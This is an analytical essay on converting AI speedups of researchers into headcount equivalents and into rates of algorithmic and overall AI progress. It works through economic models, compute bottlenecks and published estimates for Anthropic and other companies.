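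The bubble is a unit of measurement and doesn't describe how people work with AI. A commenter on Redwood Research's post pointed out that sped-up staff without AI would still write less code than normal staff with it, because writing everything by hand would still take a lot of work, and would do more of other kinds of work instead. Two companies could therefore make equal progress while one wrote far more code, so a serial multiplier of 10 doesn't imply ten times as much code.

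### Converting speed into headcount

Suppose N times as many people produce N^k times as much, where k is less than 1. If k is 0.5, for example, four times as many people produce twice as much. If the original people instead work L times as fast, and nothing else holds them up, they produce L times as much. The two changes are equally good when:

N^k = L, so N = L^(1/k)

A company with H workers would then have to add H × (L^(1/k) − 1) people to match an L-fold speedup of its existing workers. If k is 0.5, ten engineers sped up twofold match 10 × 2^(1/0.5), or 40 engineers. They match about 27 if k is 0.7, and the intuitive answer of 20 only if k is 1.

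The table gives the size of the team that would match ten sped-up engineers.

| Serial labor multiplier | k = 1 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 39 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 40 | 101 |
| 4 | 40 | 72 | 101 | 160 | 1,016 |
| 10 | 100 | 268 | 464 | 1,000 | 21,544 |

Conversely, AI that is as useful as doubling the staff has a serial multiplier of only 2^k, which is 1.41 if k is 0.5 and 1.62 if k is 0.7.

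Disagreements look bigger when people state them as headcounts. Redwood Research published Greenblatt's low-confidence guess that Claude Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial multiplier of about 1.55. Kwa's later central estimate for the company's researchers was 2.5, which is 1.6 times as high. If k is 0.5, these multipliers are equivalent to having 2.4 and 6.25 times as many people, and the second figure is 2.6 times the first.

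The conversion also works for accounts of small teams. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy writes that rebuilding the software that runs AI models for the company's Bedrock service might normally take 40 people about a year. Six very skilled engineers using Amazon's coding agent finished it in 76 days, he says. That is 456 person-days instead of 14,600, so each of the six seems to have done the work of 32 people.

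But part of that factor comes from the size of the team. If k is 0.7, 40 people produce only 3.8 times as much per day as six people, not 6.7 times. The six engineers also finished 4.8 times as fast as the estimate for 40 people, so they worked about 18 times as fast as six typical engineers would have, or about 12 times as fast if k is 0.5. Some of that speed comes from the engineers' skill. If they would have been twice as productive as typical engineers even without AI, AI's own factor falls to between 6 and 9. The estimate of 40 people for a year is also uncertain because Amazon never ran the project that way.

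### Why k is below 1, and by how much

Larger teams spend more time on coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 40 people form 780. Companies divide staff into smaller groups so that most of these pairs don't need to talk, but then somebody has to keep the groups' work consistent.

People also duplicate each other's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing, whereas a factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice. More researchers help only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

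In the short run, adding people to a late software project can delay it further, which is the main point of Brooks's law. Suppose five engineers take on five recruits. In the first month, each recruit produces 30 percent as much as an experienced engineer but takes up half an engineer's time. The team then produces 5 − 2.5 + 1.5, or 4 engineers' worth of work, instead of 5. The formula N^k can't represent this drop, because it always rises with N. It describes the output of a larger team after the recruits have settled in.

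The values of k that forecasters use for AI research are judgments, not measurements:

| Source | k | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 0.7 | Growth from 800 to 4,000 staff |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 0.3 | Growth from 4,000 to 200,000 staff |
| Forethought | 0.6 | Median assumption in a model of AI improving its own software |
| AI Futures Project | 0.5 | Conversion between parallel and serial uplift in its forecasting model |

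Greenblatt and Lifland chose their two values of the exponent k using a thought experiment. They compare a normal AI company with one that has a fifth of the staff, who are slower and less talented, and with an automated one that has 50 times the staff, who are faster and more talented. They chose the values so that the two changes in staff numbers would matter about equally. With k at 0.7, 5 times the staff produces 3.1 times the output, and with k at 0.3, 50 times the staff produces 3.2 times the output.

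*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research organization Forethought, treats the number of researchers separately from how fast they work. In its model, having 30 times as many researchers is worth as much as having the original researchers work 7.7 times as fast (30^0.6). Its hypothetical AI replaces each researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, and most of the gain comes from the speed.

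If k falls as a company grows, using a single value can give a badly wrong headcount. Suppose a company has 800 staff and its AI has a serial multiplier of 5. If k stays at 0.7, the company would need about 8,000 staff to match that multiplier without AI. With Greenblatt and Lifland's two values of k, growing to 4,000 staff gives a multiplier of only 3.1, and reaching 5 takes about 20,000.

Trammell doubts that any fixed exponent holds without limit. He argues that, with today's tools, only so many researchers can usefully work on something at once. No number of added engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. If such a limit exists, some serial multipliers have no headcount equivalent. This would explain why Cotra could doubt that any amount of hiring would be enough, even though the formula always gives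 a finite number.

It is also unclear whether a k for people applies to AI agents. Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate because they can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But copies of one model tend to share its biases, so a large number of them may pursue the same few ideas. He suggests giving groups of agents of increasing size the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and measuring how much faster the larger groups progress. The fixed period would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. He says researchers have barely studied the question.

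### "AI does 90 percent of the work"

In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 percent of the code at his company and several others. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* also reports him saying that teams were roughly ten times as productive. The second figure may seem to follow from the first, because people left with a tenth of their work could do ten times as much.

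Amodei added in the same interview that the 90 percent figure applied to many teams but not uniformly. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated that the company-wide average was about 50 percent of merged lines, with a minority of teams near 90 percent. He thought the share would be closer to 90 percent if it included any code that was at all useful, such as scripts that people run once and discard. Staff may also raise the share by using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it.

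Even if the 90 percent figure is correct, it doesn't imply a tenfold gain. In the table's example, AI writes 90 percent of the code for an engineer who works 40 hours a week. Each row drops one assumption behind the factor of 10.

| Assumption | Time for the old week's work | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Coding is the whole job, every line took equally long, and AI's lines take none of the engineer's time | 4 h | 10 |
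| The lines the engineer still writes are the hard ones, which took a fifth of the coding time | 8 h | 5 |
| Instructing the AI and checking its code also take 5 h 20 min | 13 h 20 min | 3 |
| Coding was only half the job, and AI doesn't help with the rest | 26 h 40 min | 1.5 |

In the last row, coding is three times as fast, so 20 hours of coding shrink to 6 hours 40 minutes, but the other 20 hours of work remain. The engineer is therefore 1.5 times as productive, not 10 times. By Amdahl's law, the engineer would be only twice as productive even if coding took no time. An engineer who spends the time saved on the most valuable mix of tasks might do somewhat better. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the value uplift would be √3, or about 1.73.

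The error grows in a headcount claim. A manager who believes in the factor of 10 might say that AI gives a team of ten engineers the capacity of 100. At a factor of 1.5, the team matches about 18 engineers if k is 0.7 and about 23 if k is 0.5.

Google said that AI was helping to generate 30 percent of its new code and estimated that AI had raised engineering velocity by 10 percent. Calculating the productivity gain from the share of code alone would give 1 / (1 − 0.3) − 1, or 43 percent. The AI-generated share later reached 75 percent, up from 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). By the same faulty formula, Google's engineers would have gone from 1.33 to 4 times as productive as they would be without AI in about two years.

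"Share of the work" is even harder to interpret than share of code. Greenblatt notes that people may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it isn't obvious how to count that time. He thinks that, under some definitions, AI doing 90 percent of the work is far less useful than a serial multiplier of 10.

A company also can't infer how many engineers it needs from a high share of AI-written code. Amodei said that when Claude writes 90 percent of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers" and perhaps more, because each can accomplish more. That is possible if there is enough additional software worth building.

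### When headcount figures are useful

Managers have to compare spending on AI with spending on people, and a headcount equivalent puts both in the same unit. The software company studied by He and colleagues was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026, which would be about $2.1 million a year for a team of 200. If a developer costs $200,000 a year in total, the same money would pay for about ten more developers, or 5 percent. With k at 0.7, those ten would raise output by about 3.5 percent, so AI is the better purchase if it raises output by more than that. This calculation needs only a rough estimate of the uplift, and it accounts for the extra coordination that a larger team would need and that AI avoids.

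A headcount figure also helps with planning, as long as the company counts the gain only once. Moynihan told Fortune (2025) that Bank of America could either reinvest an efficiency gain of 10 or 15 percent to grow faster or take it as profit. If each person's output rises by 10 percent, a department of 100 can produce 10 percent more or produce the same amount with 91 people, but it can't budget for both.

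The figures are most reliable for separate, similar tasks that the company has to do anyway. Customer service comes close, because one agent's chats seldom depend on another's, so k is near 1. Klarna's 853 agents would be a reasonable estimate if the company measured how long people take on the same kinds of chat, subtracted the time people spend on chats the assistant fails to resolve, and checked that customers were equally satisfied. Research and the design of new software fit these conditions much less well.

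Large multipliers are harder to convert to headcount than small ones because the result depends more on k. If AI makes a team 5 percent faster, it is worth 5 percent more staff with k at 1 and about 10 percent more with k at 0.5. If AI makes the team ten times as fast, it is worth 10 times the staff with k at 1 and 100 times with k at 0.5. A company reporting a large gain would therefore do better to publish the serial multiplier. If it also gives a headcount, it should state the k it used, the size of the original team, and whether the added workers are copies of present staff or people it could hire.

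## From a labor multiplier to a rate of algorithmic progress

If AI makes every researcher at a company ten times as fast, the company's methods improve less than ten times as fast, because the chips that run its experiments are no faster. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A formula for the rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs to include labor, experiment compute and the progress already made.

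The standard formula comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let L be labor, E experiment compute and R the research effort they produce together:

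R = L^a × E^(1 − a)

Growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

The constant θ (theta) sets the scale, and the exponents have these meanings:

- The labor exponent, a, and the compute exponent, 1 − a, are Cobb-Douglas weights.
- λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort rises by 1 percent. It is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the percentage by which progress slows down when A is 1 percent higher and research effort stays the same. It measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

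*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

### What sets the exponents

Greenblatt's rough exponents, published by Redwood Research, are 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. He also finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. He sets λ at 1, so a company whose staff worked four times as fast, with four times the experiment compute, would progress four times as fast. Setting λ at 1 is reasonable because he measures labor by speed rather than headcount.

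Spending gives a rough check on the labor exponent. A company that wants the most research for its money will add staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either brings the same gain. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries, which suggests a labor exponent of about 0.33.

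That exponent applies to headcount, and the exponent on speed should be higher. The AI Futures Project assumes that doubling the staff helps only as much as making the existing staff work 1.41 times as fast. Under that assumption, a labor exponent of 0.5 on speed equals an exponent of 0.25 on headcount. If the compute exponent is 0.5, the headcount exponent is half as large, which matches the spending shares. The spending data are therefore compatible with a labor exponent on speed near 0.5, but only if companies divide their money well between labor and compute, and extra chips don't have similarly diminishing returns.

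The data determine only the ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research, and not β itself. When progress has been steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and research inputs both tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1. Other estimates of A's growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If inputs still tripled each year, the return would be between 0.37 and 2.1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

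### Converting the multiplier

With experiment compute fixed, and before ideas have had time to get harder, everything except labor cancels when the new pace is divided by the old one:

Pace multiplier = L^a

L now stands for the serial labor multiplier. Kwa used this formula to convert the 2.83-fold uplift that he had inferred from Anthropic's code output. With Greenblatt's exponent, the pace multiplier is:

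2.83^0.55 = 1.77

Running the formula backwards gives the labor multiplier that would double the pace:

2^(1/0.55) = 3.5

With an exponent of 0.5, the pace multiplier falls to √2.83, or 1.68, and doubling the pace takes four times the labor. The table covers the whole range that Greenblatt considers plausible.

| Serial labor multiplier | Pace if a is 0.3 | Pace if a is 0.5 | Pace if a is 0.55 | Pace if a is 0.7 |
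|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 2.83 | 1.37 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 2 | 2.14 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 3.55 | 5.01 |
| Labor needed to double the pace | 10.1 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The first row is Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos Preview. A company with a labor multiplier of 2.83 has already doubled its pace if the exponent is 0.7, but would have to more than triple that multiplier to do so if the exponent is 0.3.

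Because the exponent is below 1, the conversion shrinks errors in the labor multiplier. If a survey estimate of the multiplier is twice its true value, the estimated pace is only 1.46 times its true value. Working back from the pace to the labor multiplier enlarges errors, so a pace estimate that is 20 percent too high gives a labor multiplier that is 39 percent too high.

To estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers, Cotra started from algorithmic progress that was two to three times as fast and assumed that labor and experiment compute matter about equally. The labor multiplier is then the square of the pace multiplier, or between 4 and 9. Greenblatt's exponent would give 3.5 to 7.4.

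Greenblatt has himself used more than one conversion. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he treated limited compute as a tax on the gain from faster labor. He guessed a tax of about 25 percent when labor is three times as fast, so two thirds of the new speed is gain and a quarter of that gain is lost:

1 + (3 − 1) × (1 − 0.25) = 2.5

He expected the tax to rise with the multiplier, as income tax rates do with income, and also mentioned the square root as a reasonable starting guess. His later exponent of 0.55 gives only 1.83 for the same threefold labor. His two estimates differ by more than a third, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain the conversion is.

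### When the pace has a ceiling

Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labor can produce any pace, but the pace has a ceiling if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is below 1. With compute fixed, the CES function gives:

Pace multiplier = [a × L^r + (1 − a)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, r is negative, so L^r shrinks towards zero as labor grows. The pace then approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/r). With equal weights, the formula gives these results:

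| σ | Pace with 2.83 times the labor | With 10 times | With 100 times | Ceiling | Labor needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.71 | 1.59 | 2.45 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| 0.83 | 1.64 | 2.77 | 6.0 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 3.16 | 10 | None | 4 |

The choice between these values changes the pace by less than 15 percent for a labor multiplier of 2.83, but by a factor of five for a multiplier of 100. The dispute about compute bottlenecks therefore matters much more for forecasts of fully automated research than for estimates of uplift today, unless σ is close to zero.

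The ceiling also depends on the weights. With σ at 0.71, the ceiling is 2.4 if labor's weight is 0.3 and 20 if labor's weight is 0.7.

### The dispute over compute

The argument for a low ceiling is that researchers can't work out in advance which ideas will succeed, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. Better planning saves some compute, but only up to a point. As ideas get harder to find, each advance also takes more experiments than the last.

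Epoch AI quantified this using an estimate of σ from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that the same value in AI research would cap progress at about six times today's pace, even with unlimited labor. Across the economic estimates Forethought considers, the cap ranges from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

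Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, and his team found that in AI research, the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If so, researchers who are short of compute can still find many small improvements but will miss the big ones.

Forethought nevertheless expects researchers to work around the shortage. Its objections to using estimates from manufacturing include the following:

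- In those estimates, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas automated research could raise labor by several orders of magnitude.
- They describe adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers who answered a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one instead of the median one.
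- Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies redesign production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might redesign their work in weeks.

Researchers can also get more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and making every part of the software more efficient. A washing machine factory has no close equivalent to testing an idea at a thousandth of full size. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Algorithmic progress therefore effectively increases the supply of compute, the scarce input, even if the number of chips stays the same.

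A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the largest models keep growing too. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. Algorithmic progress should therefore have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck. This is a good argument against a hard limit at the level reached so far, but it doesn't show how much further researchers can shrink their experiments before the results stop carrying over to the largest models.

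Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would not hold back progress much until labor had grown by several orders of magnitude. Its own formula suggests that compute would hold back progress sooner. With a thousand times the labor, progress is 32 times as fast if σ is 1 but only 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83.

### Two estimates that point opposite ways

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how strongly AI companies increased their compute per employee in response to rising wages and much cheaper compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

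This method gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements.

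The two results differ because the prices moved in opposite directions. Relative to wages, the price of a unit of compute fell, but the price of a full-size experiment rose because training runs grew so fast. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Spending a larger share on something that has become cheaper suggests that it is replacing other inputs, while spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive suggests that companies can't do without it.

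With equal weights and 2.83 times the labor, the pace multiplier is 1.83 if σ is 2.58, but only 1 (no gain) if σ is zero. With ten times the labor, the multipliers are 4.6 and 1.

The second version uses weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would affect the two estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

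The first version has problems too. If it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the analysis should not have changed the answer, but it did so completely. Calculating compute prices differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. That crosses below 1, but with equal weights it would put the ceiling above 300 times the current pace, so it hardly supports a tight bottleneck.

More data of this kind may not settle the question, because wages, compute prices and the size of training runs have changed together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the gain from doubling both is larger than the two separate gains multiplied together, the inputs are complements.

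### Why a jump in pace fades

The conversions so far describe the moment when AI starts to help. Afterwards, faster progress uses up ideas faster. The law of motion implies that the pace itself changes at this rate:

Growth rate of the pace = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

Before AI, companies added enough staff and chips each year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the two terms canceled and the pace was steady. Suppose AI then multiplies labor by 3.5 and that multiplier stays constant. The pace doubles at first, so A grows twice as fast and the second term doubles. After the jump, the first term returns to its old value because staff and chips are growing no faster than before. The pace therefore falls back to its old level, where the terms cancel again.

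In the example below, λ and β are both 1, and research effort would triple each year without AI. After t years, the pace multiplier is 1 / (1 − 3^(−t)/2). The last column shows how much AI would have to help to keep progress at twice the old pace, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

| Time since AI began to help | Pace if the labor multiplier stays at 3.5 | A, compared with no AI, if the multiplier stays at 3.5 | Labor multiplier needed to hold the pace at 2 |
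|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.42 | 9.6 |
| 1 year | 1.20 | 1.67 | 26 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.89 | 192 |

With a fixed multiplier, most of the extra speed is gone after a year, but A ends up twice as high as it would have been. Since A was tripling each year anyway, the company stays about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule.

Progress stays at twice the old rate only if research effort grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Staff and chips still supply a factor of 3, so AI has to supply the other factor of 3. With an exponent of 0.55, the labor multiplier must grow by a factor of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, every year.

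The path of the pace in this example does not depend on how fast A was growing before AI. If A had been growing tenfold a year, β would have to be smaller to explain the steady pace, and the path would be the same. Changing the growth rate of research effort has a larger effect. If effort would only double each year without AI, the pace after one year with a fixed multiplier would be 1.33 instead of 1.20.

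This is why Cotra estimated Anthropic's labor multiplier at about 10 after several months of faster progress, although 4 to 9 would have been enough at the start. She noted that Anthropic's staff informally estimated their uplift from internal models at about 12. By the same reasoning, the pace of progress can stay steady while AI becomes much more useful.

It also affects how to read one of Kwa's projections. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years and the labor multiplier reached 3.52, AI research would progress 5.1 times as fast (8^0.45 × 3.52^0.55). The 5.1 is the increase in research effort. The pace of progress would rise by much less, because ideas would be harder to find by then and growth in compute is part of what kept the pace steady in the past.

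### What lasting acceleration would take

Progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or chips only if better algorithms raise AI's contribution to research fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace human researchers. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so labor grows in step with A. Under Cobb-Douglas, the pace then rises over time if:

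a × λ/β > 1

With a labor exponent of 0.55 and a return to research of 1, the left side is 0.55, so progress slows down. With a return of 2.1, the highest of the values above, the left side is 1.15, so progress accelerates. If σ is above 1, labor can replace compute, and the condition loosens to λ/β > 1. If σ is below 1, extra copies eventually stop helping, and acceleration can continue only if progress would also accelerate with a constant number of people and chips, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

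This condition covers more copies of the same AI, but AI also becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They compare this with Anthropic's survey, in which staff reported a fourfold uplift from a generation of models about 16 points above those of February 2025. That averages 9 percent per point, but it is a gain in people's productivity. With a labor exponent of 0.55, the gain in research effort is closer to 5 percent per point. Both figures are averages over a period in which AI's help was growing, and they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

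Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute, and finds that both have to improve fast enough. Both did in 49 percent of simulations. The model leaves out limits on experiment compute, so the true chance could be lower.

### AI that chooses better experiments

So far, AI has counted only as labor, but it can also raise the value of experiment compute. A researcher who picks experiments well may need half as many to reach the same result, which is like having twice as many chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill under the name "experimental research taste."

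AI models worked on eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code, so the model's programming skill didn't affect the outcome. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each problem with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline. If the best expert needed 20 hours on the chip to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

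Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Writing Q for this multiplier, the conversion becomes:

Pace multiplier = L^0.55 × Q^0.45

With Q at 2.3, the second factor is 1.45. A labor multiplier of 2.83 then gives a pace multiplier of 2.58, compared with 1.77 without the second factor. Doubling the pace would take 1.8 times the labor instead of 3.5 times.

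Better experiments help even more when compute is a tight bottleneck, because they raise the ceiling on the pace of progress in proportion to Q. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4.6. The pace with 2.83 times the labor rises from 1.48 to 2.54, almost the same as under Cobb-Douglas, because σ has little effect when AI raises both inputs by similar factors.

This calculation can count the same help twice. Redwood Research's serial labor multiplier covers everything AI does for a company's researchers, which may already include suggesting better experiments. The overlap is smaller for Kwa's 2.83, since he assumed AI helps only with code. The calculation also assumes AI chooses all the experiments. If AI directed half of the experiment compute and people used the other half as well as the expert baseline, the average multiplier would be 1.65 and the second factor would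 be 1.25.

Research at an AI company also differs from the test. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems had clear scores and quick feedback, and the models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The test also ran experiments one at a time on a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means that a model reaches a result in half the time, not that it needs half as many chips.

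The growth of the compute multiplier may matter more than its current level. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, or 16-fold a year. If that growth carried over to an AI company's own research and continued, it would raise research effort by a factor of 16^0.45, or about 3.5, each year. In the example above, AI has to raise research effort threefold each year to keep progress at twice the old rate, so this growth would be slightly more than enough even if AI's help with labor stopped growing.

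The trend may not carry over. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. The models, like the experts, mostly tuned or combined known methods, and progress could slow once the gains from this run out.

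Jaffe and Sherburn also added experimental taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model, in what they call a naive extrapolation. In the extended model, if AI ran the whole laboratory, algorithmic progress would sustain its own acceleration across most of the plausible range for the value of more capable AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.

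## Multipliers on overall AI progress

Part of AI progress comes from training models with more computing power, so faster algorithmic progress doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If both triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. The overall progress multiplier is the growth rate of effective compute divided by its growth rate in a baseline period.

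When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Let f be the fraction of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and m the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

Overall progress multiplier = (1 − f) + f × m

Setting this equal to 2 gives the speedup in algorithms that doubles overall progress:

m = 1 + 1/f

Algorithms therefore have to improve 3 times as fast if f is 1/2, and 2.5 times as fast if f is 2/3. In the example where both parts triple each year, f is 1/2. At twice the pace, effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. Training compute still contributes a factor of 3, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three years of their normal progress.

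Doubling only the pace of algorithmic progress gives an overall multiplier of 1.5 or 1.67. The difference between the algorithmic and overall multipliers is easy to miss because authors call both a "progress multiplier". The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* gives a company a progress multiplier of 1.5 if it makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it. This multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take, so it isn't a labor multiplier. But it covers only algorithms, which the project said made up about half of AI progress. A company with a progress multiplier of 2 in this sense would therefore have an overall multiplier of 1.5.

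AI could also speed up the growth of training compute by bringing in revenue to buy more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, not counting Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If training compute grew 1.5 times as fast and f, the share of progress that comes from algorithms, were 2/3, algorithms would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace.

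### How much faster researchers would have to work

To find the labor multiplier that doubles overall progress, an analyst has to take two steps back from the result, first to algorithmic progress and then to labor. With fixed experiment compute and a labor exponent of a, the answer is:

L = (1 + 1/f)^(1/a)

| Labor exponent (a) | Training compute left out (f = 1) | f = 2/3 | f = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
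| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Most published estimates fall inside this table. Greenblatt's figure of about 5, in the Redwood Research post on Claude Mythos Preview, is based on an exponent of 0.55 and the assumption that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms. By the same calculation, employees who worked four times as fast would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast.

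Greenblatt also reports that the AI Futures Project's model requires a labor multiplier of about 8. That is close to the 7.4 and 9 in the last column, as expected if algorithms make up half of progress.

Kwa's figure of about 3.5 is lower because it leaves out training compute. Kwa took the exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt and solved for a doubling of the "R&D speedup", but left out Greenblatt's second step. Adding that step raises 3.52 to 5.3, which accounts for the whole difference. With Greenblatt's numbers, researchers who worked 3.5 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.67 times as fast. Kwa believed that Anthropic's figure didn't count increases in compute. If it measured algorithmic progress alone, 3.5 would be the right number to compare with it.

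Cotra thinks algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widened this range to 2 to 3 because she was unsure how large the speedup at Anthropic was and how much of it came from AI, then squared it to get her range of 4 to 9 for labor. The low end of 4 may therefore correspond to less than a doubling of overall progress. Squaring her original range gives about 6 to 9. Her later figure of 10 also allows for ideas getting harder to find.

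Anthropic's estimate was much higher. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview said that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40 given the survey's factor of 4. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this estimate, and his exponents imply that a labor multiplier of 40 would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast. The table has a value near 40, but it requires the lowest labor exponent he finds plausible and the smaller share for algorithms.

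The statement looks less extreme if "uplift" means the gain above 1. Greenblatt guessed that the model's serial multiplier was 1.55, a gain of 55 percent. Ten times that gain is 550 percent, or a multiplier of 6.5, which is close to the other estimates. Greenblatt also considered that the survey might have mostly captured impressions, in which case its figure of 40 wouldn't correspond to any defined kind of uplift. He asked Anthropic to publish its model or have outsiders review it.

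### METR's estimate for Anthropic

These estimates all start from labor, whereas METR's November 2026 assessment started from measurements of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff also reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use.

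*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

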